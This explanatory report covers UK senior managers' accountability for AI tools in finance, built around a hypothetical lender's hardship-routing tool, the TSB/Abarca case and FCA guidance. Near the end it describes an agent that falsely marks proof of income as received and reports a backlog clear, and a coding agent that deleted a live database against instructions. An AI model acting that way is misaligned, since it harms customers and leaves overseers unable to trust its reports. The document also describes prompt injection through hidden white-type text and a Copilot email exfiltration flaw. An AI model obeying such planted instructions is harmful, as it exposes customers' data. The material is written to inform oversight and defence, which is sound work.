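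The head of customer operations can take over every task in this arrangement, from choosing the samples to dealing with the vendor, but the chief operations officer remains accountable for whether the arrangement is good enough. If the head of customer operations concealed errors so well that reasonable checks would have missed them, the chief operations officer has probably not broken any rule. The chief operations officer probably has broken a rule if the weekly reports stopped arriving in May and they didn't notice until September.

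SC3 covers delegation to an appropriate person, and an AI tool does not qualify because software cannot take on a responsibility or answer for how it carried it out. A manager who has handed a decision to a model is relying on the people who chose, tested and run it, and needs to know who they are. According to Lewis Silkin, the FCA has consistently said that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or large language models.

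### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

The closest precedent for relying on a technology supplier is the PRA's action against Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, as described in the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023). After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move from the IT platform of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new one that Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, would build and run. Abarca had been chief executive of the Spanish SABIS company before joining TSB. At TSB he held SMF18, the catch-all function, and shared responsibility for outsourcing with another senior manager. Abarca was responsible for the relationship with SABIS.

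SABIS in turn relied on 85 subcontractors, with which TSB had no contracts. After TSB moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, an October 2017 report by Abarca and other executives found that testing had missed some defects and that recovery from incidents was too slow. That month, the chief risk officer told the board in a report that TSB still could not understand the full risk of SABIS's services. In February 2018 SABIS was still developing its system for managing its own suppliers.

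On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the migration, SABIS sent Abarca a letter confirming that the platform was ready. SABIS had asked four critical subcontractors for confirmations the day before, and three had replied. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. The fourth confirmation arrived on 10 April. All but one of the assurances came with caveats about outstanding tasks or tests.

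On 17 April Abarca gave the board a written attestation, with one paragraph on SABIS. It ended: "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's main memorandum on the migration was 972 pages long, but neither it nor any other board paper included SABIS's letter.

TSB migrated over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed for many customers, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took at least eight months to resolve.

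The PRA found that Abarca had relied too heavily on the letter, which partly described good intentions and expectations rather than completed work. He had not asked for an updated letter or further formal assurance from the subcontractors, or verified that SABIS had critically assessed their confirmations. He also had not ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the early problems. The Bank of England, announcing the decision, added that he had not sufficiently considered whether to investigate further before assuring the board. The subcontractors' contracts complied with the PRA's outsourcing rules, but this did not excuse him because, the PRA wrote, senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities".

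The PRA set Abarca's fine at 15% of his relevant annual income of about £777,000, which came to £116,600, and reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. It had already fined TSB £18.9 million. It did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless. He had been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017, and TSB had an elaborate governance structure, with outside consultants who produced over 40 reports. None of this made up for the enquiries he had not made about SABIS.

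The PRA concluded that Abarca's conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in that position, which is close to the test the tribunal applied to John Pottage. Pottage had commissioned investigations when problems surfaced, while Abarca had accepted a supplier's account without enough challenge. But Abarca settled, so unlike in Pottage's case, no tribunal has tested the regulator's reasoning. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* points out that the findings concerned Abarca's own assurance to the board. They do not settle whether a senior manager could be liable for conduct failings by the people they are responsible for.

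### How far the case applies to AI suppliers

Much of it applies directly. The hardship tool's vendor may have built it on another company's language model, hosted on a third company's cloud servers, and the lender may have a contract only with the vendor. If the vendor writes that its next version "will maintain accuracy for vulnerable customers", that is an expectation, like much of the SABIS letter, whereas dated results for that version on the lender's own messages would be evidence. If the tool has already misdirected people during a pilot, the chief operations officer should reassess the vendor before extending the tool to everyone.

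TSB's migration put the continuity of a bank with 5.2 million customers at risk and was practically impossible to reverse. The PRA expected care in proportion to that risk. A lender can start its hardship tool on 200 messages a week and switch it off if the results are poor, so it may reasonably begin with less assurance than Abarca needed. It would need more assurance before sending all 10,000 messages through the tool or dismissing the staff who could do the work by hand.

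Testing is also different for AI tools. Abarca could have learnt a good deal by asking SABIS which tests were outstanding. But a vendor of a language model may have finished all its tests and still not know how the tool will handle this lender's borrowers, who may write in Welsh or mention a death in passing. An updated letter from the supplier may therefore not be enough, and the firm will often have to run its own tests.

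The rules at issue might also differ from those in the TSB case. TSB's breach concerned outsourcing, and not every purchase of software is outsourcing. The FCA says its outsourcing requirements depend on the type of firm and the importance of the outsourced function. For a consumer credit lender, which the PRA does not supervise, the FCA would more likely start with the Consumer Duty or the general rules on systems and controls. But a manager would gain little if the outsourcing rules did not apply, since the conduct rules would still require reasonable steps to control the business.

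SABIS belonged to TSB's parent group, and the PRA criticised TSB for letting that lead it to rely unduly on SABIS. A lender has less reason to trust an unrelated vendor, and may also find it harder to get answers from one.

### Testing what a vendor says

According to the National Law Review, the areas for improvement in the FCA's October 2026 examples include some firms' reliance on vendors' assurances without challenging or testing them. The FCA does not say how many firms did this, but the practice may be common, given how many firms in the 2026 survey relied on such assurances. The FCA's criticism is that these firms did not check the assurances, not that they relied on them.

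The FCA spoke to around 140 firms during 2025 and acknowledged that it was a "challenge" for them to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fitted the firms' own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, an industry submission to the Mills Review, asked for clarity on how the regime applies when the supply chain includes unregulated technology companies. Addleshaw Goddard suggest that detailed due diligence on a proprietary "black box" tool may not be realistic.

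A vendor may keep its training data and methods secret for commercial reasons, and may not know them itself if it has built on another company's model. The lender can still test the tool on its own old messages without this information. A manager can therefore reasonably say that nobody would tell them how the model worked, but would find it much harder to justify not knowing how often it made mistakes. If the vendor will not allow even a trial, the manager has to consider whether to buy the tool for this purpose.

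Vendors' figures also need interpreting. Suppose a vendor truthfully reports that its tool routes 99% of messages correctly. If 300 of the week's 10,000 messages come from bereaved borrowers and all 100 errors fall among them, the tool misroutes a third of the messages from the people who most need help. The chief operations officer can ask, without being a statistician, how the figure breaks down, whose customers the vendor tested the tool on, and whether the lender is getting the same version.

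### Contract rights and notice of changes

Mondaq reports that the FCA recommends that firms consider strengthening their contracts with key vendors to require notice of model updates that might cause disruption or affect how the tool works. According to Lewis Silkin, firms in the 2026 survey were also negotiating over audit rights, transparency about training data and model limitations, incident management and liability.

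A clause requiring notice of "material changes" may not help much if the vendor decides what is material. For the hardship tool, the lender would want notice of any change to the underlying model, the vendor's instructions to it, or the thresholds for sending a message to staff. It would also want enough time to rerun its tests and, ideally, the right to stay on the old version until they are complete. The vendor would also need to pass on notices from its own model supplier. Companies sometimes withdraw old models, and the National Law Review describes an FCA example in which a firm had to redesign its product after the underlying model was retired. Another firm had avoided depending on a single provider.

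Not every firm can obtain these terms. The FCA warned in 2024 that large technology companies might offer financial firms partnerships on a "take-it-or-leave-it" basis. According to Lewis Silkin, the three largest providers of access to models accounted for 54% of the relationships firms reported in the 2026 survey, so a small lender may have little bargaining power. A manager who asks for notice and cannot get it has still taken a step worth recording. They then need to compensate, for example by rerunning a fixed set of test messages every week to catch unannounced changes, or by not using the tool for messages where a mistake would do serious harm.

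A liability clause may let the lender recover money from the vendor after a failure, but it does not transfer the chief operations officer's accountability to the vendor.

Good contract terms are also not enough on their own. The PRA stressed in Abarca's case that a firm's actual oversight must meet the intent of its contract. Suppose the lender negotiates 30 days' notice of any model change, and the vendor sends the notice to a procurement mailbox that nobody checks. The vendor has met its obligation, and the chief operations officer will have to explain why nobody reran the tests.

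## How well a manager must understand the tool

A senior manager needs some understanding of an AI tool to question the people who run it. People disagree about how much, mostly because they use "understand" to mean different things. For the lender's chief operations officer, it could mean knowing how the language model behind the hardship tool works or knowing which borrowers the tool misdirects, and the officer could know either one without the other.

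### Kinds of understanding

Technical understanding means knowing how a model computes its results. A manager can fully understand a traditional credit scorecard in this sense. The scorecard might add 40 points for a long-held job and subtract 60 for a missed payment, so anyone with a copy can work out why an applicant scored 510. A large language model does far more arithmetic. It converts the words of a message into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers that its developer set during training, and calculates which words should come next. A manager could learn this general process in an afternoon, but even the developer usually cannot trace the arithmetic to explain why the tool labelled one widow's message as a bereavement and another's as a routine request.

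Working understanding means knowing what the tool is for, what it does in the firm's process and where it is unreliable. For the hardship tool, this includes knowing that the serious mistake is to send a vulnerable borrower down the automated route, and that the tool makes this mistake more often when the borrower mentions a death late in the message. People learn this by specifying the job, testing the tool and reading the messages it got wrong. They don't need access to the model's internals to do so.

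A manager also needs to be able to challenge the people who run the tool, which means noticing when an answer does not make sense and knowing when to bring in someone else. A good briefing is not enough. A manager who learnt the tool's weak points in March might still not notice that the July report no longer covers bereaved borrowers.

The model is only one part of the tool, and the other parts are much easier to understand. The vendor's instructions to the model are probably in plain English. A rule that sends every message containing the word "funeral" to trained staff takes a line or two of code, and the lender wrote the standard options itself. The Bank of England and the FCA discuss AI with outside experts in a consortium. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members noted that most uses of generative AI involve several connected models and components.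 They wanted firms to test the whole system as well as its parts, since a supplier can update one model without changing the others.

### What the FCA expects

In its October 2026 examples, the FCA said it does not expect senior managers to be experts in every technical detail of a model. But they must understand enough to exercise appropriate oversight and challenge within their business area, according to Mondaq (2026). The National Law Review adds that the FCA's good practice includes seeking information and expertise where needed. This is close to the FCA's older guidance on the conduct rules.

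The FCA is therefore asking managers for a working understanding of the tool and the ability to challenge it. Other people can supply the technical understanding, but the firm needs access to it. Mondaq reports that the FCA wants compliance, risk and internal audit to have the expertise to challenge AI tools and the authority to intervene. It is normal for a chief operations officer not to be an engineer. If nobody at the lender can assess what the vendor's engineers say, the officer needs to find someone who can, perhaps by hiring someone or paying for an independent review.

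According to Lewis Silkin, the FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex systems in technical detail, but it is concerned about firms that focus solely on how a model works instead of demonstrating good outcomes. Those remarks are mainly about what firms tell consumers, but a board paper can also explain how a model works without showing that its outcomes are good.

It is hard to say how many firms meet this standard. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, nearly half of the firms that used AI reported only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2025, Tom Mutton of the Bank cited another figure from the survey, 34%, first as the share of firms that fully understood their models and later as the share that did not. Only the first is consistent with nearly half having a partial understanding. It is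 also unclear which kind of understanding the firms had in mind.

In the 2026 survey, most firms did not rely on deep technical understanding of their third-party systems. Lewis Silkin asks how much visibility into those systems is realistically necessary. Under the FCA's October position, the survey finding would not be alarming if the firms had tested the tools thoroughly on their own cases instead of relying on vendors' assurances.

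### The explainability objection

Innovate Finance, which represents UK financial technology companies, raised a more basic problem in its evidence to Parliament. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A senior manager must understand what they control, including the AI tools used in their area.
2. Nobody can fully explain how a modern AI model reaches its results.
3. A senior manager who uses such a model therefore cannot meet the duty.

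If a senior manager must fully understand every tool they oversee, one whose area uses a language model fails in their duty from the day it launches, however careful they are. HCR Law reports that stakeholders have called it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand.

The second premise has credible support. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records an October 2025 hearing at which the MP John Grady cited Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, for the view that not even the people who build these systems fully know what goes on inside them. Jonathan Hall, then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, agreed that no one fully understands the models. Several participants at the Bank's roundtables also thought risk managers could no longer be expected to understand how increasingly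 complex models map inputs to outputs.

### David Geale's reply

Grady then asked whether the FCA would create a new senior management function for AI, so that senior people properly understood the risks. David Geale, the FCA's executive director of payments and digital finance, answered that "'I did not understand it' is not a defence".

The rest of Geale's answer was milder than that remark, which on its own sounds as if managers must understand everything. Geale said that a manager should understand "what you are deploying" or "what you are seeking to achieve". The "or" matters because a manager can know exactly what a tool is meant to achieve without any technical understanding of it. Geale then talked about designing services to meet a need, having clear outcomes in mind and being able to measure them.

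Geale had already told the Treasury Committee that FCA supervisors would look at what the firm designed the tool to do, what it produced and what controls the firm had in place. He would not expect them to look at the individual model, because "They are not coders". The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, asked how anyone would see a glitch between the intention and the outcome. Geale pointed to complaints, cases at the ombudsman and trends in the products sold, and said that under the senior managers regime somebody was "on the hook". He conceded that the FCA itself would probably not spot a rogue piece of data.

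The FCA can reasonably expect the chief operations officer to know the hardship tool much better than FCA supervisors do. The officer has only one such tool and chose to use it, whereas the FCA regulates around 50,000 firms, according to Geale. But it would be odd for the FCA to punish the officer for not examining the inside of the model when it does not examine the inside of models itself.

Geale also said that the FCA had previously taken enforcement action in high-cost, short-term credit, the market that includes payday loans, where a firm did not adequately understand its algorithm and the outcomes were not good enough. Because the case involved both failures, we cannot tell from it whether poor understanding alone would have been enough. The action he described was against a firm, and he knew of no similar intervention over AI specifically.

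A manager does not need a defence until the FCA has identified a reasonable step that they failed to take, so it is slightly imprecise to say that not understanding the tool is "not a defence". Learning enough about the tool may well be that step, since the FCA's enforcement guidance lists failures of understanding among the things it considers. A manager who admits to not understanding the tool could therefore be helping the FCA establish part of its case.

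### Why the objection fails, and what is left of it

The argument works only if both premises are about the same kind of understanding. If the first premise means technical understanding, it is false, because neither the statute nor the FCA's guidance requires that of every senior manager. The premise is true if it means working understanding and the ability to challenge, but then the conclusion does not follow. The lender can find out that the hardship tool often misses deaths mentioned in passing, even if nobody can explain how the tool reads a message. HCR Law say that whether there is a conflict depends partly on whether one accepts that AI systems cannot be understood, but I think it depends more on what one means by understanding them.

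Hall made much the same distinction. He said a firm's understanding has to be "almost full" where the risk is material and can be less where the risk is small. The methods he then listed mostly concern how the model behaves, so a firm may be able to meet this standard even if no one can fully understand the model. A firm can limit what the model does, test it, look for surprises, compare it with a simplified version and have a way to switch it off. The Bank of England's minutes record that the consortium's workshop on explainability also settled on a definition based on outcomes, including whether a system is behaving as intended.

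Managers have always relied on people whose thinking they could not inspect. Legal 500 reports that Hall returned to this in a speech published in November 2026, where he called AI agents a "new age of delegation" and argued that the risk of an agent departing from its principal's aims was an old one. The comparison is useful, but it overstates how well a manager can understand and predict the software. A manager can ask a loan officer to explain a decision, and an officer who handles a bereaved borrower well one day will probably do so the next. A language model may cope with one wording and fail on another that seems almost identical to a person, so managers have to rely more on testing.

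A manager also needs some sense of how little a small test can show. Suppose the vendor tries the tool on 50 messages from bereaved borrowers and finds no mistakes. When a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 50 messages, that is about 6%. If 300 bereaved borrowers write in each week, the tool could be misdirecting 17 or so of them. Finding no mistakes in 300 messages would lower the limit to about 1%, or three people a week. The chief operations officer does not need to know the formula, but should ask how many messages of this kind the vendor tested.

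Good results so far are not enough either. Chris Coghlan, another MP on the committee, had audited an American investment bank's models of collateralised debt obligations (bundles of debts such as mortgages) in 2007. He said he "didn't have a clue what was in those models" and doubted that anyone at the bank did, except possibly the mathematicians who built them. Hall replied that the high ratings of these products depended on a low correlation between the mortgages, meaning that borrowers in different places would not all default together. A director who could not follow the mathematics could still have asked what would happen if house prices fell everywhere at once. A director who looked only at outcomes would have been reassured until it was too late. Working understanding must therefore include the assumptions on which a tool's good results depend. For the hardship tool, one such assumption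 is that its messages will continue to resemble the ones in the test.

A firm may know that a tool will sometimes fail without being able to find out in which cases. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) imagine a manager who approves a tool after a successful pilot, having been advised that it might perform unexpectedly in some cases because of limits in the technology that nobody could overcome. Processing times fall from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the same result as before, but the tool fails badly in the other 5% of cases. Addleshaw Goddard believe there would be strong arguments that the manager was not personally culpable, but say that the point is arguable under the current regime.

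Much would depend on what the manager understood about the possible failures. Knowing that a few customers might have to wait and resubmit a form is very different from knowing that a few might lose their homes. If nobody can say who will be affected or how badly, the manager can recognise that uncertainty and keep the tool away from decisions where a mistake would do serious harm. The manager can still meet the duty to take reasonable steps, but perhaps only by using the tool for less than the firm had hoped.

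### AI agents

On 24 November 2026 the FCA published guidance for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that plan to develop or deploy AI agents in financial services. The FCA told them to show that they understand the systems they use, including how autonomous those systems are, what risks they create and what controls would manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*). Senior managers must take reasonable steps to understand the risks from AI in their areas. The Paypers reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the system or bought it.

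The guidance to "understand the systems you use" is consistent with the FCA's October position, because a manager can learn about a system's autonomy, risks and controls without knowing how the model computes its outputs.

The hardship tool is a borderline case of an agent because it only sends each message to one of two places. It would clearly be an agent if the lender also let it grant payment breaks and change direct debits. The chief operations officer would then need to know how long a break it could grant without approval, which customer records it could open or change, and how it would handle requests its rules did not cover.

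Senior managers should judge a tool's autonomy from its actual permissions as well as the vendor's description of its purpose. Infosecurity Magazine notes that agents without strict access controls have gained access to sensitive systems and data even while pursuing legitimate aims. If the vendor says the agent "only handles payment breaks" but its login lets it edit any customer's account, a chief operations officer who knows only the vendor's description does not yet understand the agent's autonomy.

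The words "in real time" mean that a monthly report is not enough, because an agent could grant several thousand unsuitable payment breaks before anyone read it. An example of stress is a large local employer closing and the week's requests rising from 10,000 to 30,000, more than the trained staff can handle. The officer should know beforehand whether the extra messages would wait in a queue or whether someone has set the tool to send more of them down the automated route when staff are busy, which the vendor may regard as a helpful feature.

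### Whether explanations help people judge a model

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, told the Treasury Committee that the right test of explainability depends on the use. For a credit model, she would expect a firm to record which variables best predicted the decision and to check that the results matched its expectations. This is harder for a tool that labels hardship messages, because a message doesn't come as a set list of variables. A language model can write a reason for its label, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached the label.

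Even accurate explanations can mislead. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due*, published in February 2025, describes an online experiment on how to explain credit decisions to consumers. Participants received different kinds of explanation and judged whether an algorithm-assisted decision was wrong. Some errors came from incorrect data about the applicant and others from flaws in the algorithm's decision logic.

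The kind of explanation significantly affected how well people judged the decisions, and the effect varied with the type of error. According to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, from the Australian finance industry body AFIA, simply listing the data the algorithm had used made it harder for participants to spot incorrect data. This is surprising, since the list presumably included the wrong figure. The same list helped people challenge flawed logic. AFIA also reports that transparency increased participants' confidence, which may have been misplaced if they were missing errors.

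The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which 87.5% of judgements were correct. The researchers used this figure as a baseline for deciding how many participants to recruit for the main experiment, which was more complex. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. They also divided the usual 5% significance threshold among three main analyses, or about 1.7% each, to reduce the risk of a false positive.

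The participants were judging consumer credit decisions online. Trained hardship staff might do better, or they might be more rushed. I think the experiment is a reason to test explanations before relying on them. The lender could give staff 100 old messages, 20 of which the tool had misclassified, and show half the staff the tool's reasons and half only its labels. If the staff who saw the reasons found fewer of the 20 mistakes, the chief operations officer should not count the explanations as a safeguard.

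### What the chief operations officer should be able to answer

No regulator has published a list of questions that a manager must be able to answer without help. For the hardship tool, a reasonable list would be:

- What is the tool for, and what happens to a borrower on each route?
- Which borrowers must reach a trained person, and who decided that?
- Which kinds of message does the tool get wrong, and what happens to those borrowers?
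- Who tested it, on whose messages and how recently?
- What can it do without a person's approval, and which records can it open or change?
- How would we find out that the vendor had changed the model?
- What would make us suspend it, who can do that on a Friday evening, and who would then sort the messages?
- Whom do I ask about things I cannot judge myself, and are they independent of the vendor?

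A senior manager can look up exact figures and does not need to know how many parameters the model has. But a manager who has to ask the vendor which borrowers the tool works poorly for cannot challenge the vendor's account of the tool.

A manager might be asked which borrowers must reach a trained person. A poor answer would be that the model has learnt from millions of conversations and "picks up vulnerability from the tone". That lets the model define vulnerability, and Lewis Silkin report that the FCA has warned against relying excessively on language models to identify it without appropriate testing and safeguards. A good answer would be that the head of lending's team keeps a list that includes bereavement, serious illness, domestic abuse and any mention of self-harm. The team reviews the list every month, and last month it added gambling after staff noticed several cases. If the tool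 is unsure, the message goes to a person. This answer borrows from the live list in the FCA's October examples.

When a non-executive director asks which messages the tool gets wrong, the chief operations officer might explain that it converts each message into numerical vectors, weighs the relationships between the words and achieves 99% accuracy. This answer could be true without telling the director who was being harmed by the errors.

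A better answer is that the tool is weakest when a borrower mentions a death in passing. In September the lender tested it on 300 old messages from bereaved borrowers, and the tool sent 12 down the automated route. The lender receives about 300 such messages a week, so perhaps a dozen people a week would get the standard options when they needed a conversation. It has since added a rule that sends any message mentioning a death or a funeral to staff, and is rerunning the test to see whether the rule works. It has not yet tested enough messages in Welsh to know how the tool handles them, so for now those go to staff too.

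## Which failures a manager must look for

A failure mode is a distinct way a tool can go wrong, with its own cause, warning signs and harm. It has to be specific enough for staff to test for, unlike "the AI might make mistakes". One example is a tool that sends borrowers down the automated route when they mention a death late in a long message.

No manager can list every way a language model might fail, or reasonably guard against a failure they had no reason to expect. Whether a manager must look for a particular failure therefore depends largely on whether it is foreseeable, although the Act does not use that word.

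### What the manager could have foreseen

A manager should anticipate some failures without testing for them. Software companies routinely withdraw old products, so the model behind the hardship tool will eventually be withdrawn. If the lender has no plan for that, the chief operations officer cannot blame bad luck.

Other failures appear only in testing. Nobody could tell from the vendor's description that the tool misses borrowers who write "I start chemo on the 4th" and never use the word "ill", but running it on a few hundred old messages would show this. The officer is then judged on whether a competent manager would have ordered that test. For a tool that sorts people in financial difficulty, a competent manager surely would have.

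There are also failures that nobody could reasonably have found. Suppose a phone company releases an update that turns a dictated "my wife passed" into "my wife past". The tool coped with every misspelling in its tests, but it treats this one as a remark about an old marriage. The officer is not culpable for the first few days of errors. Once a member of staff spots the pattern, the officer must take reasonable steps to stop the errors.

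Whether a failure was foreseeable depends largely on how the regulator describes it. A manager could not have foreseen the phone update, but could have foreseen that borrowers would spell things in odd ways. Negligence law has the same difficulty, and courts there generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact way it came about was. The law is unsettled on how broadly a regulator may describe a failure under the duty of responsibility, so a manager would be prudent to assume the broader description.

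Managers need to limit the damage from failures nobody has thought of, as well as test for known ones. According to the Bank of England, members of the AI consortium suggested in February 2026 that some higher-risk uses may need predefined circuit breakers, which stop a system when it crosses a set limit. A circuit breaker on the hardship tool might suspend the automated route if the share of messages going to trained staff suddenly halved, whatever the cause.

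### Confident false statements

A language model writes by producing likely text, so it may answer a borrower's question even when the lender's documents do not cover it. The answer reads as fluently as a correct one, so the borrower cannot tell the difference and acts on it.

The hardship tool is fairly safe in this respect as long as it only picks a route and the lender has written the standard options. If the lender let it compose replies, it might tell someone that a six-month payment break "won't affect your credit file" when it will. The harm would appear months later, perhaps when the borrower applied for a mortgage. Earlier signs would be replies that mention options the lender does not offer, different answers to the same question, and customers who quote promises that staff do not recognise.

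In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, inaccurate outputs from generative AI were among the main risks that firms perceived. The survey did not measure how often these errors occur, and firms seldom publicise their own failures, so some of the clearest incidents come from outside finance. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

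### Worse performance for some customers

A tool can work well for most people and badly for a few. This usually happens because the smaller group describes the same need in different words, and the developers had few examples of those words when they trained or tested the tool.

Suppose the hardship tool is 98% accurate, so it misroutes 200 of the week's 10,000 messages. About 250 of the messages come from borrowers who are seriously ill, all of whom should reach a trained person. The errors might fall like this:

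| Borrowers | Messages a week | Misrouted | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seriously ill | 250 | 80 | 32% |
| Everyone else | 9,750 | 120 | 1.2% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

A seriously ill borrower's message is about 26 times as likely as anyone else's to be sent to the wrong place. That amounts to 80 people a week, or 4,160 messages a year, even though the 98% figure is still true.

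The average hides this because each group counts only in proportion to its size. If the group makes up a share *s* of all messages, and the error rates are *g* inside the group and *r* outside it, the overall error rate is *s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × *r*. Here that is 0.025 × 32% + 0.975 × 1.2%, or about 2%. The group's 32% error rate adds only 0.8 percentage points to that total. A tool that misrouted every message from a seriously ill borrower and no others would still be 97.5% accurate.

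The average also gives every error the same weight. Many of the other 120 may be routine requests that went to trained staff by mistake, each taking a few minutes of staff time. An error does much more harm when a borrower starting chemotherapy gets a form instead of a phone call. Cancer counts as a disability under the Equality Act, so the lender might face a discrimination claim as well as questions under the Consumer Duty.

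One warning sign is a fall in the number of seriously ill borrowers who reach trained staff. If staff used to speak to 230 a week and now speak to 170, the other 60 are probably still ill but not getting through.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the FCA found in its October 2026 examples that firms that use AI safely test consumer outcomes across different consumer characteristics and scenarios. An overall accuracy figure does not show how outcomes vary across them.

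### Drift and changes to the supplier's model

A tool can start to perform worse even if nobody changes it. The lender may have tested the hardship tool on messages that borrowers wrote themselves in 2025. Since then, some borrowers have started asking an AI assistant to write for them. A message that would have begun "I don't know what to do" now arrives as three polite paragraphs headed "Request for temporary forbearance". If the tool partly relied on distress in the wording, it will treat more of these borrowers as routine cases. Lenders should expect more such messages, because the FCA and three other regulators issued a joint statement on 30 October 2026 about personal agents that act for consumers, including by communicating with businesses.

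This kind of drift is slow enough that no single week looks alarming. The share of messages that the tool sends to trained staff might fall from 20% to 16% over six months, even though no fewer borrowers are in serious trouble. The Paypers reports that some firms in the FCA's examples had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed, which would make a gradual decline even harder to notice.

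A supplier can cause the same problem overnight by changing the model. Consortium members told the Bank of England that firms may have little control over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice, and may have limited ability to see changes in performance. If the supplier does not announce an update, the only sign may be a sudden jump in the lender's figures or a change in the style of the tool's text.

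New versions are often better on average, which can mislead a manager if they are worse for one group. Suppose an update to the hardship tool raises weekly errors among seriously ill borrowers from 80 to 100 but cuts those among all other borrowers from 120 to 50. Overall accuracy rises from 98% to 98.5% and the vendor reports an upgrade, even though the tool now sends two in five seriously ill borrowers down the wrong route.

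### Instructions hidden in the input

A language model receives the vendor's instructions and the borrower's message as one run of text, and it cannot always distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Someone can exploit this by attaching a letter with an instruction in white type to treat the account as a priority. The model may follow this instruction even though a person reading the letter would not see it.

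The damage depends on what the tool can do. The hardship tool only chooses between two routes, so the worst result is probably that a fraudster reaches a trained employee, who may well become suspicious. If the tool could also look up accounts and write replies, a fraudster could use a hidden line to request another customer's address. The warning signs are a result unrelated to the visible message, or an attempt to open records other than the sender's. Innocent text can have a similar effect, for example if a borrower pastes in an adviser's email that begins "Please disregard the earlier form".

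In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant leak internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Many UK financial firms give their staff similar assistants, and a manager might not think of them as exposed to outsiders.

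### An agent that exceeds its authority

An AI agent can also overstep when nobody is attacking it. This usually happens when it has a broad goal and broad permissions. Suppose the lender's agent can grant payment breaks, and someone instructs it to clear the backlog of requests by Friday. Some requests lack the proof of income that the lender requires. The agent marks the proof as received, grants the breaks and reports that the backlog is clear. Nobody authorised this, but the agent's permissions let it edit that field. Some borrowers now have a break that does not suit them and will owe more interest when it ends.

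A manager could notice that the backlog was shrinking faster than the documents were arriving. The manager could also check the log of actions that the access controls blocked, since an agent that repeatedly tries to open records it does not need may eventually find an unprotected one.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a project's live database, although he had told it not to change anything. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which is more dependable than a firmer instruction because it changes what the agent can reach.

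UK firms have given few agents broad autonomy, which may be why there is little public evidence of such failures in finance. The regulators want to hear about them early, and the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. An action that the access controls blocked could be a near-miss, so the lender needs to record blocked actions as well as completed ones. It also needs to know which agents it has, and Lewis Silkin report that the FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of them.

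### Losing the model or the provider

The National Law Review reports that the FCA criticised firms for building products around a single model without a viable alternative or an exit plan. One of those firms lost access to its model and had to redesign its product.

To change models, a firm would have to redesign the product, because developers adjust a tool's instructions, thresholds and rules to suit one model. A different model may respond to the same instructions by sending twice as many messages to staff, or by writing a paragraph where the lender's system expects one word. The lender would have to adjust everything again and repeat every test, possibly against a deadline set by the supplier.

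A provider can also fail without warning. If the hardship tool went down for a week, the lender would have 10,000 messages to sort by hand. At five minutes each, that is about 833 hours of work, or a 35-hour week for 24 people. A fallback plan to process requests manually is little use if the lender no longer employs those people. The delay would harm borrowers who miss a payment while they wait.

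This failure gives the clearest warning signs, such as a supplier announcing a retirement date, raising its prices sharply or suffering several short outages. Few firms seem ready, though. According to Lewis Silkin, only a minority of firms in the 2026 survey had tested exit plans, and the three largest providers of cloud and computing services accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. Several lenders might therefore lose their tools on the same day, and temporary staff would be hard to find.

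### Testing before launch

The Paypers reports that the FCA found some firms had deployed automated customer journeys without sufficient testing. A customer journey is everything a customer goes through to get something done, so a lender has to test more than whether the tool picks the right route. Suppose the automated route asks borrowers to upload a payslip before it shows them any options. Someone who lost their job last month has no payslip, and cannot continue if the page offers no way to reach a person. An employee who tried the page as an unemployed borrower would quickly find this problem. The Paypers lists excluding vulnerable consumers by default among the poor practices, and Lewis Silkin describes the FCA's concern about the barriers that inflexible automated journeys create.

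The tool's routing needs a larger test. The lender should take a random sample of its own recent messages, which the vendor has not seen and so could not have used to tune the tool. Because past routing decisions also contain mistakes, trained staff should decide afresh where each message should have gone, ideally with two people judging each one separately.

A random sample may include too few people from a small group to measure that group's error rate reliably. Among 100 random messages, only two or three would come from seriously ill borrowers. With the error rates in the table above, there is a 45% chance that the test would include no misrouted messages from this group. A random test of 1,000 messages would include about 25 from the group and might show eight errors, but the true error rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 52%. The lender can fix this by collecting extra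 messages from each group that matters. With 80 errors in 250 messages from seriously ill borrowers, the range narrows to between 27% and 38%, which clearly shows that the lender has a serious problem.

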